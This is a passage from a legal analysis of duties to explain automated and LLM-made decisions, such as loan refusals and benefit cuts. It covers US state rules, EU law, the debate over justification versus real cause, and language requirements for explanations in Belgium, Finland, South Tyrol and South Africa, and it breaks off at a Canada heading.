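Suppose an agency ends someone's coverage because its system has matched them to another person's wages. An LLM's explanation that "your income is above the limit" would correctly state the agency's conclusion but would not reveal the mistaken match. The recipient could respond more effectively if the notice named the employer and the wages the agency had counted.

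Courts may look beyond the wording of a notice. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities challenged cuts to their Medicaid care budgets, which Idaho calculated with a statistical tool. A federal court ruled in 2016 that the tool was so unreliable that its use violated due process, so better explanations alone would not have cured the problem. An agency whose LLM makes unstable decisions would face a similar objection, even if it accurately explained in each letter how the model had reached its result.

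### Colorado and California

Rules in two American states would extend duties to explain decisions across several fields from January 2027. Colorado replaced its earlier AI Act on 14 May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly), covers automated technology that materially influences decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services.

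Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, the organisation must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. It must also explain how to get more information, correct personal data and request human review. The statute does not expressly require the principal reasons for the decision, but it directs the attorney general to write rules that clarify the required content.

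The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would fill that gap by requiring organisations to give specific and accurate principal reasons for a decision. If a reason is an inference, such as a guess about someone's socioeconomic status, the organisation would have to identify both the inference and the data behind it. An organisation that can't accurately explain why the technology influenced the decision would not comply.

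Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that employers won't be able to use a tool for employment decisions if its supplier can't provide the principal reasons behind an individual output. An LLM supplier could not easily solve this by adding a button that generates reasons, because the employer would need evidence that those reasons were true.

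The statute excludes tools that a person uses only to draft, translate or summarise material for human review. An LLM that only writes the explanation for a refusal based on a scorecard may therefore fall outside the definition of automated decision-making technology. But the scorecard may still be covered, and the organisation would remain responsible for giving an accurate notice. Under the August draft, lenders could largely rely on a federal adverse action notice, provided it arrives within 30 days and includes the additional information Colorado requires on data and rights.

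The final rules may differ from the interim draft, which the department issued on 6 October. It scheduled a hearing for 26 October and invited comments until that day (Colorado Attorney General's Office, 2026). In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions still went beyond the statute and that businesses would get the final rules only shortly before they took effect on 1 January 2027. The department had promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", but had not offered a binding grace period.

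The January starting date may change. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) describes it as conditional on the attorney general finishing the rules in time, and Davis Wright Tremaine warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended after xAI challenged the earlier law. The October draft still kept the January date.

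California's privacy agency adopted rules in 2025 for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in fields such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. If a person asks, a business must explain why it used the technology, how the technology processed the person's information to produce an output about them, and how the business used that output. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027.

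The explanation has to concern the output about that person, so a generic description would not be enough. A self-explanation would address that output, but the business would have to test it first. The rules do not apply where a human is genuinely involved in the decision. California's privacy law also exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, which excludes many bank loan files.

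The table compares the rules for these fields. Its last column covers the wording of each rule and, where noted, the case law or draft rules that interpret it.

| Rule | Trigger | Required content | Does the text demand the actual reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, section 1002.9 (US) | Refusal of credit or other adverse action | Specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to request them | Yes. The commentary requires the factors "actually considered or scored" |
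| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 (EU) | Rejection, and a request if the lender used automated processing | Notice of rejection and rights; on request, the assessment, logic, risks and effects on the decision | Not expressly, but the lender must explain how the processing affected the decision |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 (EU) | A decision that an automated system took or supported | An explanation; written reasons for serious decisions such as suspension | Yes. The contact person must clarify the reasons "leading to the decision" |
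| Digital Services Act, Article 17 (EU) | A restriction because content is illegal or breaks the terms | Facts, use of automation, legal or contractual ground, and ways to challenge it | Yes, for the facts and ground "relied on" |
| EU Charter, Article 41(2)(c) | A decision by an EU institution or agency | Reasons | Not expressly. Case law requires the reasoning that the institution followed |
| French rules on administrative algorithms | An individual decision that used an algorithm | Disclosure of its use; on request, its contribution, data, parameters and operations | Yes, for how the algorithm treated the person |
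| Due process and Medicaid rules (US) | Loss of an existing benefit; for Medicaid, also a refused claim | Specific reasons, and a way to contest the decision | Not expressly, but the reasons must support the action and allow a challenge |
| Senate Bill 26-189 (Colorado) | An adverse outcome that automated technology materially influenced | The decision, the technology's role, and rights | Not in the statute. The August draft rules require accurate principal reasons |
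| Privacy agency rules (California) | A request about a significant decision without genuine human involvement | Purpose, logic, output and its use | Not expressly, but the business must explain how the technology produced the output |

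## Is a sound justification enough, or must the explanation report the real cause?

Some duties to explain, such as the one in Article 41 of the EU Charter, require reasons but do not expressly require the reasons that produced the decision. An organisation might therefore argue that a lawful reason that fits the facts is enough, even if an LLM supplied it afterwards and it made no difference to the outcome.

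Suppose the Brussels bank's lending policy allows it to refuse anyone who earns less than 2,000 euros a month, and the applicant earns 1,900. Low income alone would justify refusing the loan, but it was not enough to make the model refuse, since the model granted the loan at the same income when the missed payments were removed. Whether the letter citing low income is acceptable depends on whether an explanation should justify the decision, reveal its real basis, or help the person act.

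### Reasons that someone can review

Much of legal practice treats an explanation as a justification. An appeal court asks whether the law and the evidence support the reasons in the judgment, and does not usually investigate what first inclined the judge towards one side. Judges and officials often write their reasons after deciding, and that alone does not make the reasons worthless. The Brussels letter states a ground, so the applicant can dispute the income figure or argue that the minimum is unlawful, and a court can settle the matter.

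*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) cites two statements of the view that a sound justification is enough. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt holds that data protection law requires a justification of automated decisions, not an account of how the system arrives at them. Kaminski and Urban want the justification to let people challenge a decision's "normative grounds", meaning the standards that could make it right. Zerilli writes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainable AI also aims to help people assess whether a decision is justified.

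*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) proposes building explanations as arguments, because legal rules have exceptions and people can contest how they apply. In one method it describes, a past case becomes three rules: one favours the claimant, one favours the defendant, and one settles which prevails. For the loan, low income might support refusal, a steady job might support approval, and the bank's policy would rank the two. An applicant could challenge any of these steps. But if an LLM made the decision in some other way, the argument would show only that the refusal was defensible.

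### People also misreport their reasons

Research on introspection, people's ability to observe their own thinking, seems to support the view that a sound justification is enough. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

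In another experiment, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer, such as the brand Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. The students said they named Tide because it was the best-known detergent or because their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices by inferring a likely cause from general beliefs about what influences such choices. These explanations are correct when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues suspected that small LLMs do something similar, since their replies seemed to follow the everyday associations of the items in a financial file. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, compares Nisbett and Wilson's experiments with cases where models follow a planted hint without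 acknowledging it.

The stocking experiment does not show that people are always wrong about their reasons, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected mistakes. They also accepted that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied choices more like a credit officer's. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes that differed in nine features, such as size and nearby traffic, and then reported how much each feature had mattered to them.

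In two studies of how people chose homes, the weights people reported had average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 with the weights researchers inferred from their choices. For films, the average correlation was 0.57. Some people relied on a single feature, which made their task easy, but without them the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. People also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen every choice did.

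The closest experiment with LLMs, by Plunkett, produced correlations of 0.54 and 0.50, as Singh and colleagues report. These figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers had first trained the models on 5,000 choices that followed random weights. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) also found that prolonged training on decisions can lead a model to report its learned preferences accurately. Models that reported accurately used more similar internal computations for deciding and reporting than models that misreported. Measuring this similarity might one day help a bank check a model's explanation of its own decision, but the experiment covered only a restricted task.

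*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A shopper might know that she compared the stockings and judged one pair the finest, without knowing why it seemed finest. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it does little for someone who suspects discrimination. If an applicant's surname made an officer read the file more harshly, the applicant needs to know about that influence, however well the officer remembers reading the file.

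The experiments show that it would be unfair to expect a perfect account of every influence on a decision. But they do not excuse the Brussels letter, because the shoppers had no way to test their reasons, whereas the bank has rerun the model and knows that the missed payments decided the case.

### The real basis of the decision

Most loan files contain something that could justify a refusal. If citing any lawful ground satisfied the duty to explain, a lender could refuse for a bad reason and give a good one, and any mistake in the Brussels payment records would go unnoticed.

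The same problem can hide discrimination. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe how the Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. It was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality, and the authorities demanded money back from families it had wrongly flagged. Suppose one of these families had received a letter giving an incomplete form as the reason. That might well justify a check, but the family would not have learned that nationality had helped to single them out.

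However, even knowing the real basis for a decision may not reveal whether it was fair. Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that people usually rely on intuition to judge a rule that has been described to them. Missed payments sound relevant to lending, so a refusal because of them seems reasonable. But people value machine learning partly because it finds patterns that defy intuition. If a model refused people for applying late at night, an applicant who was accurately told this would still wonder whether the time was a sensible predictor or a proxy for shift work.

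Selbst and Barocas want explanations of how developers built the model, as well as of the model itself. An applicant refused by a bank needs the real reason to spot an error in their own file. But one refusal letter cannot show whether the bank refuses some groups more often than others, so proving discrimination may take the bank's records on thousands of other people.

### An explanation the person can use

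Wachter and colleagues propose counterfactuals to help a refused person who wants to understand the decision, contest it, or get a different result next time. The idea draws on philosophical work on belief, in which a fact q explains why someone believes p when they would stop believing p if q were false. In their example, someone trusts a person for being a Capricorn. That explanation is true of the believer, although star signs have nothing to do with honesty. Likewise, a counterfactual about a loan has to be true of the lender's system, but it does not show that the system is sensible.

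The explanation can still be very useful. An applicant who knows that the decision depended on income can check that one figure instead of everything the lender holds, which Wachter and colleagues say could be tens of thousands of items. They also suggest that a lender could promise by contract to approve the loan if the applicant meets the stated condition within a set period.

Advice based on a counterfactual can fail if changing one fact also changes another. For example, a better-paid job might raise the applicant's income but reset their length of employment. Wachter and colleagues also accept that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to detect bias and may not be enough when someone needs to understand the rationale for a decision.

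### When the bank and the applicant want different things

A developer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation available, but a bank that has refused a loan may prefer one that the applicant cannot challenge. Bordt and colleagues call the bank's setting adversarial and argue that explanations produced after a decision are trivial or harmful in such settings.

Their main reason is that the bank can influence the explanation without lying. They applied four standard methods to one model's prediction about one person and got markedly different results. SHAP gave considerable weight to the first of 12 items in the file, while a method derived from DiCE gave the most weight to the ninth. On German credit data with 20 features per person, a common type of model had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual, so a bank could choose whichever suited it.

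Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique "true reason" for a decision. This is a serious problem for anyone who demands the one real cause, but some reasons are still better than others. A method that measures small influences might include the Brussels applicant's income. A method that left out the missed payments would be hard to defend, since removing them reversed the decision.

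The researchers advise examiners who can run the system to ignore its explanations and test its decisions directly. That makes sense for a regulator looking for discrimination across thousands of files, but it does not help an applicant who cannot run the system and wants to know why the bank refused their loan.

*The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) rejects such explanations as "fool's gold" and recommends directly interpretable models where appropriate, even though they may be less accurate. For lending, this would favour a scorecard over an LLM. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing this in adversarial settings.

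All these arguments concern conventional models and explanation methods. An LLM probably gives a lender more freedom, because staff can generate ten letters and send the one that is hardest to contest.

### Can anyone be held to the reason?

The comparison with judges and officials leaves out that they can be held to account for the reasons they give. Suppose a credit officer had refused the Brussels loan because of low income. A lawyer could ask what she had looked at and compare her answer with her notes. If she approved the next applicant with an income of 1,800 euros, an auditor could ask why the minimum no longer applied. If she had invented the reason, she could lose her job.

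An LLM also answers questions, but each answer is newly generated text that needs checking like the first. The reason given in the letter does not constrain how the model treats the next file unless someone adds it to the model's instructions or training. The model also has no job or money to lose. Its advantage over the officer is that, if the bank has kept the same version, a tester can change the file and run the model again without it remembering its earlier decision.

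Unlike the model, the bank can keep records, have staff answer questions, apply the stated reason to later cases and take legal responsibility for the letter. But signing the letter does not achieve all this. If the bank tells one applicant that the minimum income is 2,000 euros and keeps lending to people who earn less, it has not bound itself to that reason. The reruns suggest that this may well be happening, because the model would have approved an applicant who earned 1,900 euros and had no missed payments.

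### If low income could have justified the refusal

Suppose another rerun shows that the model would have approved a loan of 3,000 euros instead of 5,000. The bank could then choose between three letters:

| Reason in the letter | Does it justify the refusal? | Does it reveal the real basis? | Can the applicant use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income is below the bank's minimum | Yes, if the bank applies that minimum consistently | No | Only to challenge the income figure or the policy. A higher income alone would not have secured the loan |
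| The bank's records show three missed payments | Yes, if the policy treats them as a ground for refusal | Yes | Yes, if the records are wrong. Otherwise it may offer little to act on |
| A loan of 3,000 euros would have been approved | No | Only in part | Yes, if a smaller loan would help |

Someone who wants only a justification that can be reviewed could accept the letter about income. Someone who wants the real basis for the decision would insist that the explanation report the missed payments, even if the applicant could do nothing about them. Someone who cares mainly about practical use might prefer the offer of a smaller loan, although it would leave a mistake in the payment records undiscovered.

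The model approved the application when the missed payments were removed from the file, which suggests that the bank would not have refused the loan anyway. A credit officer could now review the application and refuse it for low income, but that would be a new decision with its own reason. The bank should present it as one, because it would not explain the original refusal.

A sound justification is therefore useful, but it cannot replace the real basis for the decision when the organisation knows, or could easily find out, that the two differ. The letter should give the missed payments as the reason, and could add the smaller loan as an option.

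### Which view the legal wording supports

Some legal wording supports the view that an explanation must report the real cause, because it refers to what happened in the case. Examples are the principles "actually applied" under the GDPR, the factors "actually considered or scored" under Regulation B, and the reasons "leading to the decision" in the Platform Work Directive. An organisation cannot satisfy such wording by giving a ground it could have used but did not.

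The Medicaid rule on reasons "supporting the intended action" is closer to a demand for justification. The Digital Services Act requires both a justification and the real cause, because a platform must disclose the facts it relied on and explain why the content broke the law or its terms. Article 86 of the AI Act arguably requires both too. Its duty to explain the "main elements" of a decision leaves some room for a justification, but its duty to explain the system's role requires an account of the part the system actually played.

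Legal wording rarely suggests that an explanation is sufficient just because it is useful. A counterfactual explanation may sometimes be enough under the GDPR, but Wachter and colleagues found no sign that the regulation is meant to help people get a better result next time. Regulation B does not require lenders to tell applicants how to qualify either.

The EU Charter's general duty to give reasons leaves the most room for a justification written after the decision. However, the case law on the reasoning "followed" by an authority makes it risky for the authority to give a reason that it knows played no part in the decision.

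## In which language must an explanation be given in the European Union?

Suppose the Brussels bank corrects its letter to name the missed payments, but still writes in French. The Dutch-speaking applicant may not be able to read it. Most EU laws that require explanations don't specify a language, so the required language depends on how regulators interpret words such as "intelligible" and on national language laws.

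### Four standards

A law can require an official language of the place, the language of the service or contract, a language the person understands, or the person's mother tongue. For a Dutch speaker who borrows from a Dutch-language bank in Antwerp, all of these are Dutch. They differ for a Polish builder who lives in Antwerp, speaks good English and applied for a loan through an English-language app:

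| Standard | Language for the builder | A rule that uses the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Official language of the place | Dutch | The Flemish decree on company documents required by law |
| Language of the service or contract | English | EU payment services law, if the parties have agreed on a language |
| A language the person understands | English or Polish | EU asylum procedure law |
| Mother tongue | Polish | Finland's Sámi Language Act, for Sámi speakers only |

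If the law requires only a language the recipient understands, the sender can choose among the languages that person knows. A mother-tongue rule removes that choice. In Finland, for example, an authority covered by the Sámi Language Act can't refuse to use Sámi on the grounds that the person also speaks Finnish.

Some rules accept more than one language. Under the Payment Services Directive, 2015/2366, the terms of a payment account must be in an official language of the member state where the provider offers the service, or in another language the parties agree on. EU law on serving court papers abroad lets a defendant refuse documents that are neither in a language they understand nor in the official language of the place of service. Rechtspraak's *Dagvaarding collectieve vordering TikTok Technology Limited*, a 2021 Dutch summons, includes a notice of this right for the company being sued.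 Under this rule, a defendant in Antwerp can't refuse papers in Dutch just because they can't read Dutch.

### What "intelligible" means in the GDPR

Article 12(1) of the GDPR requires information to be intelligible and in "clear and plain language". That phrase concerns style, and the regulation does not specify whether a controller must write in Dutch, French or another language. Regulators have nevertheless interpreted Article 12(1) as imposing a duty to translate.

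The Article 29 Working Party, the group of data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), defined "intelligible" in its *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017) as understandable to an average member of the intended audience. Under the guidelines, a controller that targets people who speak another language should provide an accurate translation. Signs of targeting include a website in that language, options for a specific country, and payment in a member state's currency.

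This standard mostly requires an explanation in the language of the service. The Polish builder could expect English from a lender with an English-language app, and Polish only if the lender also seeks Polish-speaking customers.

The guidelines mainly cover the general notices under Articles 13 and 14. The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2022) apply the same advice on language to replies under Article 15, which include the explanation of an automated decision. They add that a controller offering a service in a country should also offer answers in the language people there understand.

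That advice assumes one language per country, but Belgium has three official languages. A bank could argue that French is enough because millions of Belgians understand it. The argument is weak for a bank with a Dutch-language website because, under the earlier guidelines, the bank would count as targeting Dutch speakers.

The EDPB also tells controllers to take account of any particular needs they know about, including those a person mentions in the request. Its examples are children, elderly people and people with disabilities, so applying this to language is an inference. The inference is reasonable because an access request written in Dutch is evidence of what the applicant can read. An explanation in an unfamiliar language also does little to help the applicant contest the decision.

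Neither set of guidelines binds a court. But one authority has imposed a large fine on the basis of this reading.

### TikTok's English privacy policy

TikTok gave its users in the Netherlands a privacy policy only in English from 25 May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, until 28 July 2020. Most of the app was in Dutch, and the sign-up screen told users in Dutch that they were agreeing to the policy. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the company €750,000. Its decision, *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2021), sets out both sides' arguments.

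TikTok pointed out that the Netherlands had ranked in the top three of an international index of English proficiency since 2011. The authority replied that many users were under 16, and that good English can't be taken for granted at that age. A research firm had estimated that about 830,000 Dutch children under 18 used the app. TikTok also relied on pop-up messages and its help pages, but the pop-ups did not contain everything Article 13 requires, and children would have had to look for the help pages.

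TikTok then argued that a company should not be punished under terms as open-ended as "intelligible". The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens held that a company offering its app mostly in Dutch could have known that an English-only policy would break the rule. The authority's range of fines for this type of breach started at €300,000, and TikTok's fine was at the top of that range. TikTok lodged an objection, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA* (2021).

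The decision repeatedly stresses the protection of children and concerns a general notice rather than an explanation of an individual decision. However, the authority described translation as the minimum that intelligibility requires whenever a controller targets speakers of another language, and said that this applies especially to children. The same rule should therefore cover adults, such as someone refused a loan, although an authority might treat a breach affecting them as less serious.

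Deceptive Design's *TikTok's ex officio investigation by Dutch DPA* classifies the breach as "language discontinuity", meaning that a service switches language at the point where the user needs information. An organisation could easily do the same by serving customers in Dutch but forwarding its LLM's explanations in English. It would then be in much the same position as TikTok, and arguing that Dutch people know English well would be a poor defence.

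### No general right to one's own language

The applicant might hope for a broader right under EU law to receive any important decision in their own language. Urrutia and Lasagabaster, in *Language Rights as a General Principle of Community Law*, argue for language rights as a general principle of EU law, and count more than 60 native languages in the 27 member states. Schilling, in *Language Rights in the European Union*, is sceptical, and writes that they criticise the EU for falling short of a "supposedly required respect" for such rights.

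In *Kik* (C-361/01 P, 2003), the Court of Justice rejected a general right. Christina Kik, a Dutch lawyer, applied in May 1996 to register "KIK" as an EU trade mark. The trade mark office accepted applications in any official language, but applicants had to name English, French, German, Italian or Spanish as a second language for possible disputes with other parties. Kik named Dutch as both languages, and the office rejected her application.

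She lost at first instance in 2001 and again on appeal. The Court held that the treaties' references to languages do not give every citizen a right to have anything that might affect their interests written in their own language. The office's rules treated the official languages differently, but the Court considered it proportionate, given the cost of translation, to limit disputes to the most widely known languages.

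Kik lost, but her side called the result a Pyrrhic victory for the office, according to Agence Europe's *Alicante Trademark Office gets confirmation of principle of inequality* (2003). Pinsent Masons' *Community trade marks hit language barrier* explains that the office now had to deal with an application in the language the applicant had used to file it. The choice of languages remained limited in disputes with other parties.

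Under *Kik*, the Brussels applicant cannot rely on a general principle of EU law, but specific provisions such as Article 12 of the GDPR can still require a translation in particular circumstances.

Article 41(4) of the EU Charter gives anyone the right to write to the EU's institutions in one of the 24 treaty languages and receive an answer in the same language. Writers can choose any of these languages, whatever their mother tongue, but a Catalan speaker cannot insist on Catalan because it is not one of the 24. The right does not cover letters from banks or national authorities.

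### When a national language rule goes too far

Member states can impose their own language requirements, but free movement rules limit them. The leading case is *Las* (C-202/11), which the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Decree of the Flemish Community* (2013) summarises.

Anton Las, a Dutch national living in the Netherlands, became chief financial officer of a company in Antwerp in 2004. His contract and his 2009 dismissal letter were both in English. A Flemish decree required employers based in the Dutch-speaking region to draft such documents in Dutch, and documents in other languages were void. Las relied on the decree to avoid the terms of his contract and claim more severance pay.

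The Court accepted Belgium's aims of protecting its official languages, letting employees read documents in their own language and making labour inspections effective. But the parties to a cross-border contract may not know Dutch, and they need a shared language to give informed consent. A law that also allowed an authentic version in a language known to all parties would restrict free movement less and still achieve these aims. The requirement to use only Dutch was therefore disproportionate.

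The decree covers more than employment. Lancos, in *Linguistic Diversity Meets the Free Movement of Workers*, quotes it as applying to "company acts and documents required by law". If a court counts an explanation as such a document, a bank based in Antwerp could have to explain a refusal to the Polish builder in Dutch. *Las* would support the bank if it wanted to give an English version equal status, but it does not give the builder a right to demand one.

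*Las* also has little effect on purely domestic cases. Lexgo's *Which is the suitable language for my employment contract* notes that the judgment helps where a language rule threatens free movement within the EU, and contrasts such cases with purely Belgian employment. A Belgian bank's letter to a Belgian resident about a local loan would ordinarily be domestic too.

### Asylum decisions

EU law takes the most account of a person's own language abilities in asylum cases. Under the Asylum Procedure Regulation (2024/1348), which has applied since 12 June 2026, an authority must inform applicants of its decision in a language that they understand or are reasonably supposed to understand. An official language of the host country is not enough if the applicant can't understand it.

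A stronger duty makes sense here because asylum applicants usually had no chance to learn the host country's language before the procedure began, and a mistaken refusal can endanger their lives. For some refusals, states may also set an appeal deadline as short as five days, which leaves little time to find a translator.

The words "reasonably supposed to" weaken the duty. An authority might assume that every applicant from Turkey reads Turkish, although a Kurdish applicant may have had little schooling in it. Software that selects the language by nationality would repeat that mistake in every similar case. Recording the language in which the applicant gave their account would be safer.

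A duty to inform someone of a decision also may not require translating all its reasons. The previous directive, 2013/32, required this language only for the result and for information on how to challenge it, and only if no legal adviser was helping the applicant. By comparison, Directive 2010/64 entitles criminal suspects who do not understand the language of the proceedings to a written translation of essential documents, including the charge and the judgment.

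### The AI Act and the Digital Services Act

Article 86 of the AI Act requires "clear and meaningful explanations" but does not specify a language, although the Act addresses the language of other documents. Providers must translate the declaration that their system complies with the Act into a language that national authorities can easily understand. Under Recital 72, instructions for use should be in a language that deployers can easily understand, as the member state determines. The Act has no comparable provision for the person who receives an explanation.

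A rejected job applicant would have to argue that an explanation they can't read is not meaningful to them. The regulators' interpretation of "intelligible" supports this argument by analogy. An employer that advertised the job and interviewed the applicant in Dutch would find it hard to justify an explanation in English.

The Digital Services Act has a similar gap. Article 14(6) requires very large platforms to publish their terms in the official languages of every member state where they offer their services. For Belgium, that means Dutch, French and German. Article 17 requires the statement of reasons for a restriction to be "clear and easily comprehensible", but does not specify a language.

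A user in Ghent might therefore have a Dutch version of the rule they supposedly broke but receive the reasons for their suspension in English. The statement must also help the user challenge the decision, which is a good argument for writing it in the language of the account. The platform could reply that lawmakers required official languages for the terms but not for the statement. A court has to decide whether "comprehensible" means comprehensible to this user or to users in general.

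### Belgium, Finland and South Tyrol

National language laws answer the question more directly, but they mostly bind public bodies.

Belgium's constitution leaves people free to choose their language, and allows laws to regulate its use only for certain matters, including the acts of public authorities. In Brussels, which is officially bilingual, the coordinated laws of 1966 require local authorities to deal with a private person in the language that person uses, provided it is Dutch or French. Federal departments must do the same, and for them the language can also be German. An administrative act that breaches these laws is void. If an act is void only because of its form, the authority can replace it with one in the correct language.

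Companies face a much lighter rule. Article 52 of the coordinated laws requires them to write legally required documents in the language of the region where they have their place of business, which in Brussels can be either French or Dutch. The article requires a company to use the individual's language only in documents addressed to its staff, not in those addressed to customers.

Finland protects a person's own language only if it is Finnish or Swedish, the two national languages. Section 17 of the constitution gives everyone the right to use either language before courts and other authorities and to receive official documents in that language. How this right applies depends on the authority. If a state authority or a bilingual municipality issues a decision in the other national language, the person can generally get a free official translation. A municipality is bilingual if at least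 8% of its residents, or at least 3,000 people, speak the minority language.

Speakers of other languages have a narrower right in Finland. In matters that an authority can start itself, such as recovering an overpaid benefit, it must arrange interpretation and translation for a party who doesn't know the language it uses. An ordinary bank has no general duty under the Language Act to serve customers in both national languages.

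In South Tyrol, a largely German-speaking province of Italy, public offices must reply in the language of the person's request. If an office writes first, it must use the person's presumed language. The rule also covers private companies that run public services under a concession, but not ordinary banks. Eurac Research's *Enforcing language rights of minorities in practice* explains that if the rule is broken, the person can ask the issuing authority to annul the act. This request temporarily suspends the act's effects, and if the authority refuses it, the person can appeal to the administrative tribunal. Most complaints concern missing or incomplete German.

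EU law can extend such regional rights to outsiders. In *Rüffer* (C-322/13), a German woman sued over a skiing accident in South Tyrol and wanted to conduct the case in German. The Court of Justice held that Italy could not limit the right to use German in the province's civil courts to Italian citizens who live in the province.

### Is the French letter in Brussels lawful?

The required language depends largely on who sends the explanation. If a public welfare centre in Brussels, rather than a bank, had refused the loan, and the applicant had applied in Dutch, the centre would have to reply in Dutch. Belgian law has required administrative decisions to state their reasons since 1991, so the explanation would be part of the decision and would also have to be in Dutch. A decision in French would be void even if the applicant read French perfectly.

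The language of the bank's refusal letter is probably lawful. Article 52 lets a company based in Brussels choose French, and the Consumer Credit Directive does not name a language for the notice of rejection. The bank has less freedom when the applicant asks for an explanation under the GDPR, because Article 12 applies to the reply. The explanation that borrowers can request under the directive must also be "clear and comprehensible".

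| Sender and earlier dealings | Refusal letter only in French | GDPR explanation only in French |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels authority; the person used Dutch | Void | Unlawful |
| Brussels bank; it offers its service in Dutch and the person applied in Dutch | Probably lawful | Probably not intelligible enough |
| Brussels bank; it works only in French and the person applied in French | Probably lawful | Probably lawful, unless the bank knows the person can't read it |
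| Bank based in Flanders | Probably unlawful, if the notice counts as a document required by law | Probably unlawful on the same condition, and doubtful under the GDPR |

The third row is the hardest to judge. A Dutch speaker who applied in French may understand a short letter in French, and the bank never sought customers in Dutch. If the applicant writes in Dutch that they can't follow the explanation, the bank knows that this applicant has a particular need. The EDPB's guidelines would support a Dutch reply, or at least an oral explanation in Dutch, but no provision of the GDPR expressly requires either.

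Someone in Brussels who reads only Arabic has a weaker claim to an explanation in their language. Belgian law gives them no right to one from the authority, and the GDPR helps only if the bank targets Arabic speakers or has to accommodate a need it knows about. The bank may offer a translation anyway, since an LLM can produce one cheaply, but it must then make sure the translation still gives the right reason.

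## How do multilingual countries outside the European Union combine duties to explain with language rights?

In Belgium, the refused applicant had to combine a data protection right to an explanation with language laws written for other purposes. People in most multilingual countries outside the EU face the same task. The two kinds of law may cover different organisations or documents, so someone can have a right to reasons but not in a language they read, or a right to letters in their own language but no right to reasons. South African credit law is unusual because a single Act grants both rights.

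### South Africa

Section 62 of South Africa's *National Credit Act* (2005), as reproduced by acts.co.za, requires a lender that refuses credit, cuts a credit limit or declines to renew a card to give the "dominant reason" in writing if the consumer asks. Section 63 gives consumers the right to receive any document required under the Act in an official language they read or understand, according to the National Credit Regulator's *Right to information in official language*. Since section 62 requires a written reply, the reply should count as such a document.

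Suppose a lender in Durban uses an LLM that refuses a Zulu speaker a loan because she missed three payments. If she asks why, she can expect a letter in Zulu that names the missed payments. A letter in perfect Zulu about her income would meet the language duty in section 63 but not the duty in section 62 to give the dominant reason. The lender also can't send a long list of factors without identifying the main one, so it has to find out which factor mattered most.

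South Africa has 12 official languages, but a lender does not have to offer them all. A consumer's right to a particular language applies only as far as is reasonable, given factors such as practicality, expense and the needs of the people the lender ordinarily serves. A registered lender must propose at least two of the languages to the regulator. Under section 63(7), it must then use the one the consumer chose.

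Some lenders offer fewer languages. HBZ Bank's *National Credit Act* gives the bank's language policy, which the regulator approved, as the single word "English". This is hard to reconcile with the duty to propose two languages, though the bank could rely on the general test of what is reasonable for its customers. LLMs make translation cheaper, so if their translations are accurate, expense is a weaker reason for offering only English.

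A court enforced the language right in *Standard Bank v Dlamini* (2013), which *A consumer's right to plain language and to be informed* discusses. The bank sued a Zulu-speaking man who could barely read and had returned a car he bought on credit. It lost, partly because it had not shown that anyone explained his rights in a language he understood. The case was about the terms of a credit agreement, so it is an inference that the same rule would cover the reasons for refusing credit.

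Section 71 of the Protection of Personal Information Act generally bans decisions with legal or substantial effects that rest solely on automated profiling. The section applies to credit and also to automated judgments of someone's reliability or performance at work. One exception covers contracts. A company that relies on it to turn someone down must let the person respond and give them enough information about the "underlying logic" to do so.

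Section 71 does not mention language. A person could argue that information they can't read does not enable them to respond. But section 63 would not help them, because it covers only documents that the credit law itself requires.

Public bodies in South Africa must give adequate written reasons on request, and each national department must choose at least three official languages for government purposes. But the department that turns down a Venda speaker's application may not have chosen Venda.

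### Canada's federal government

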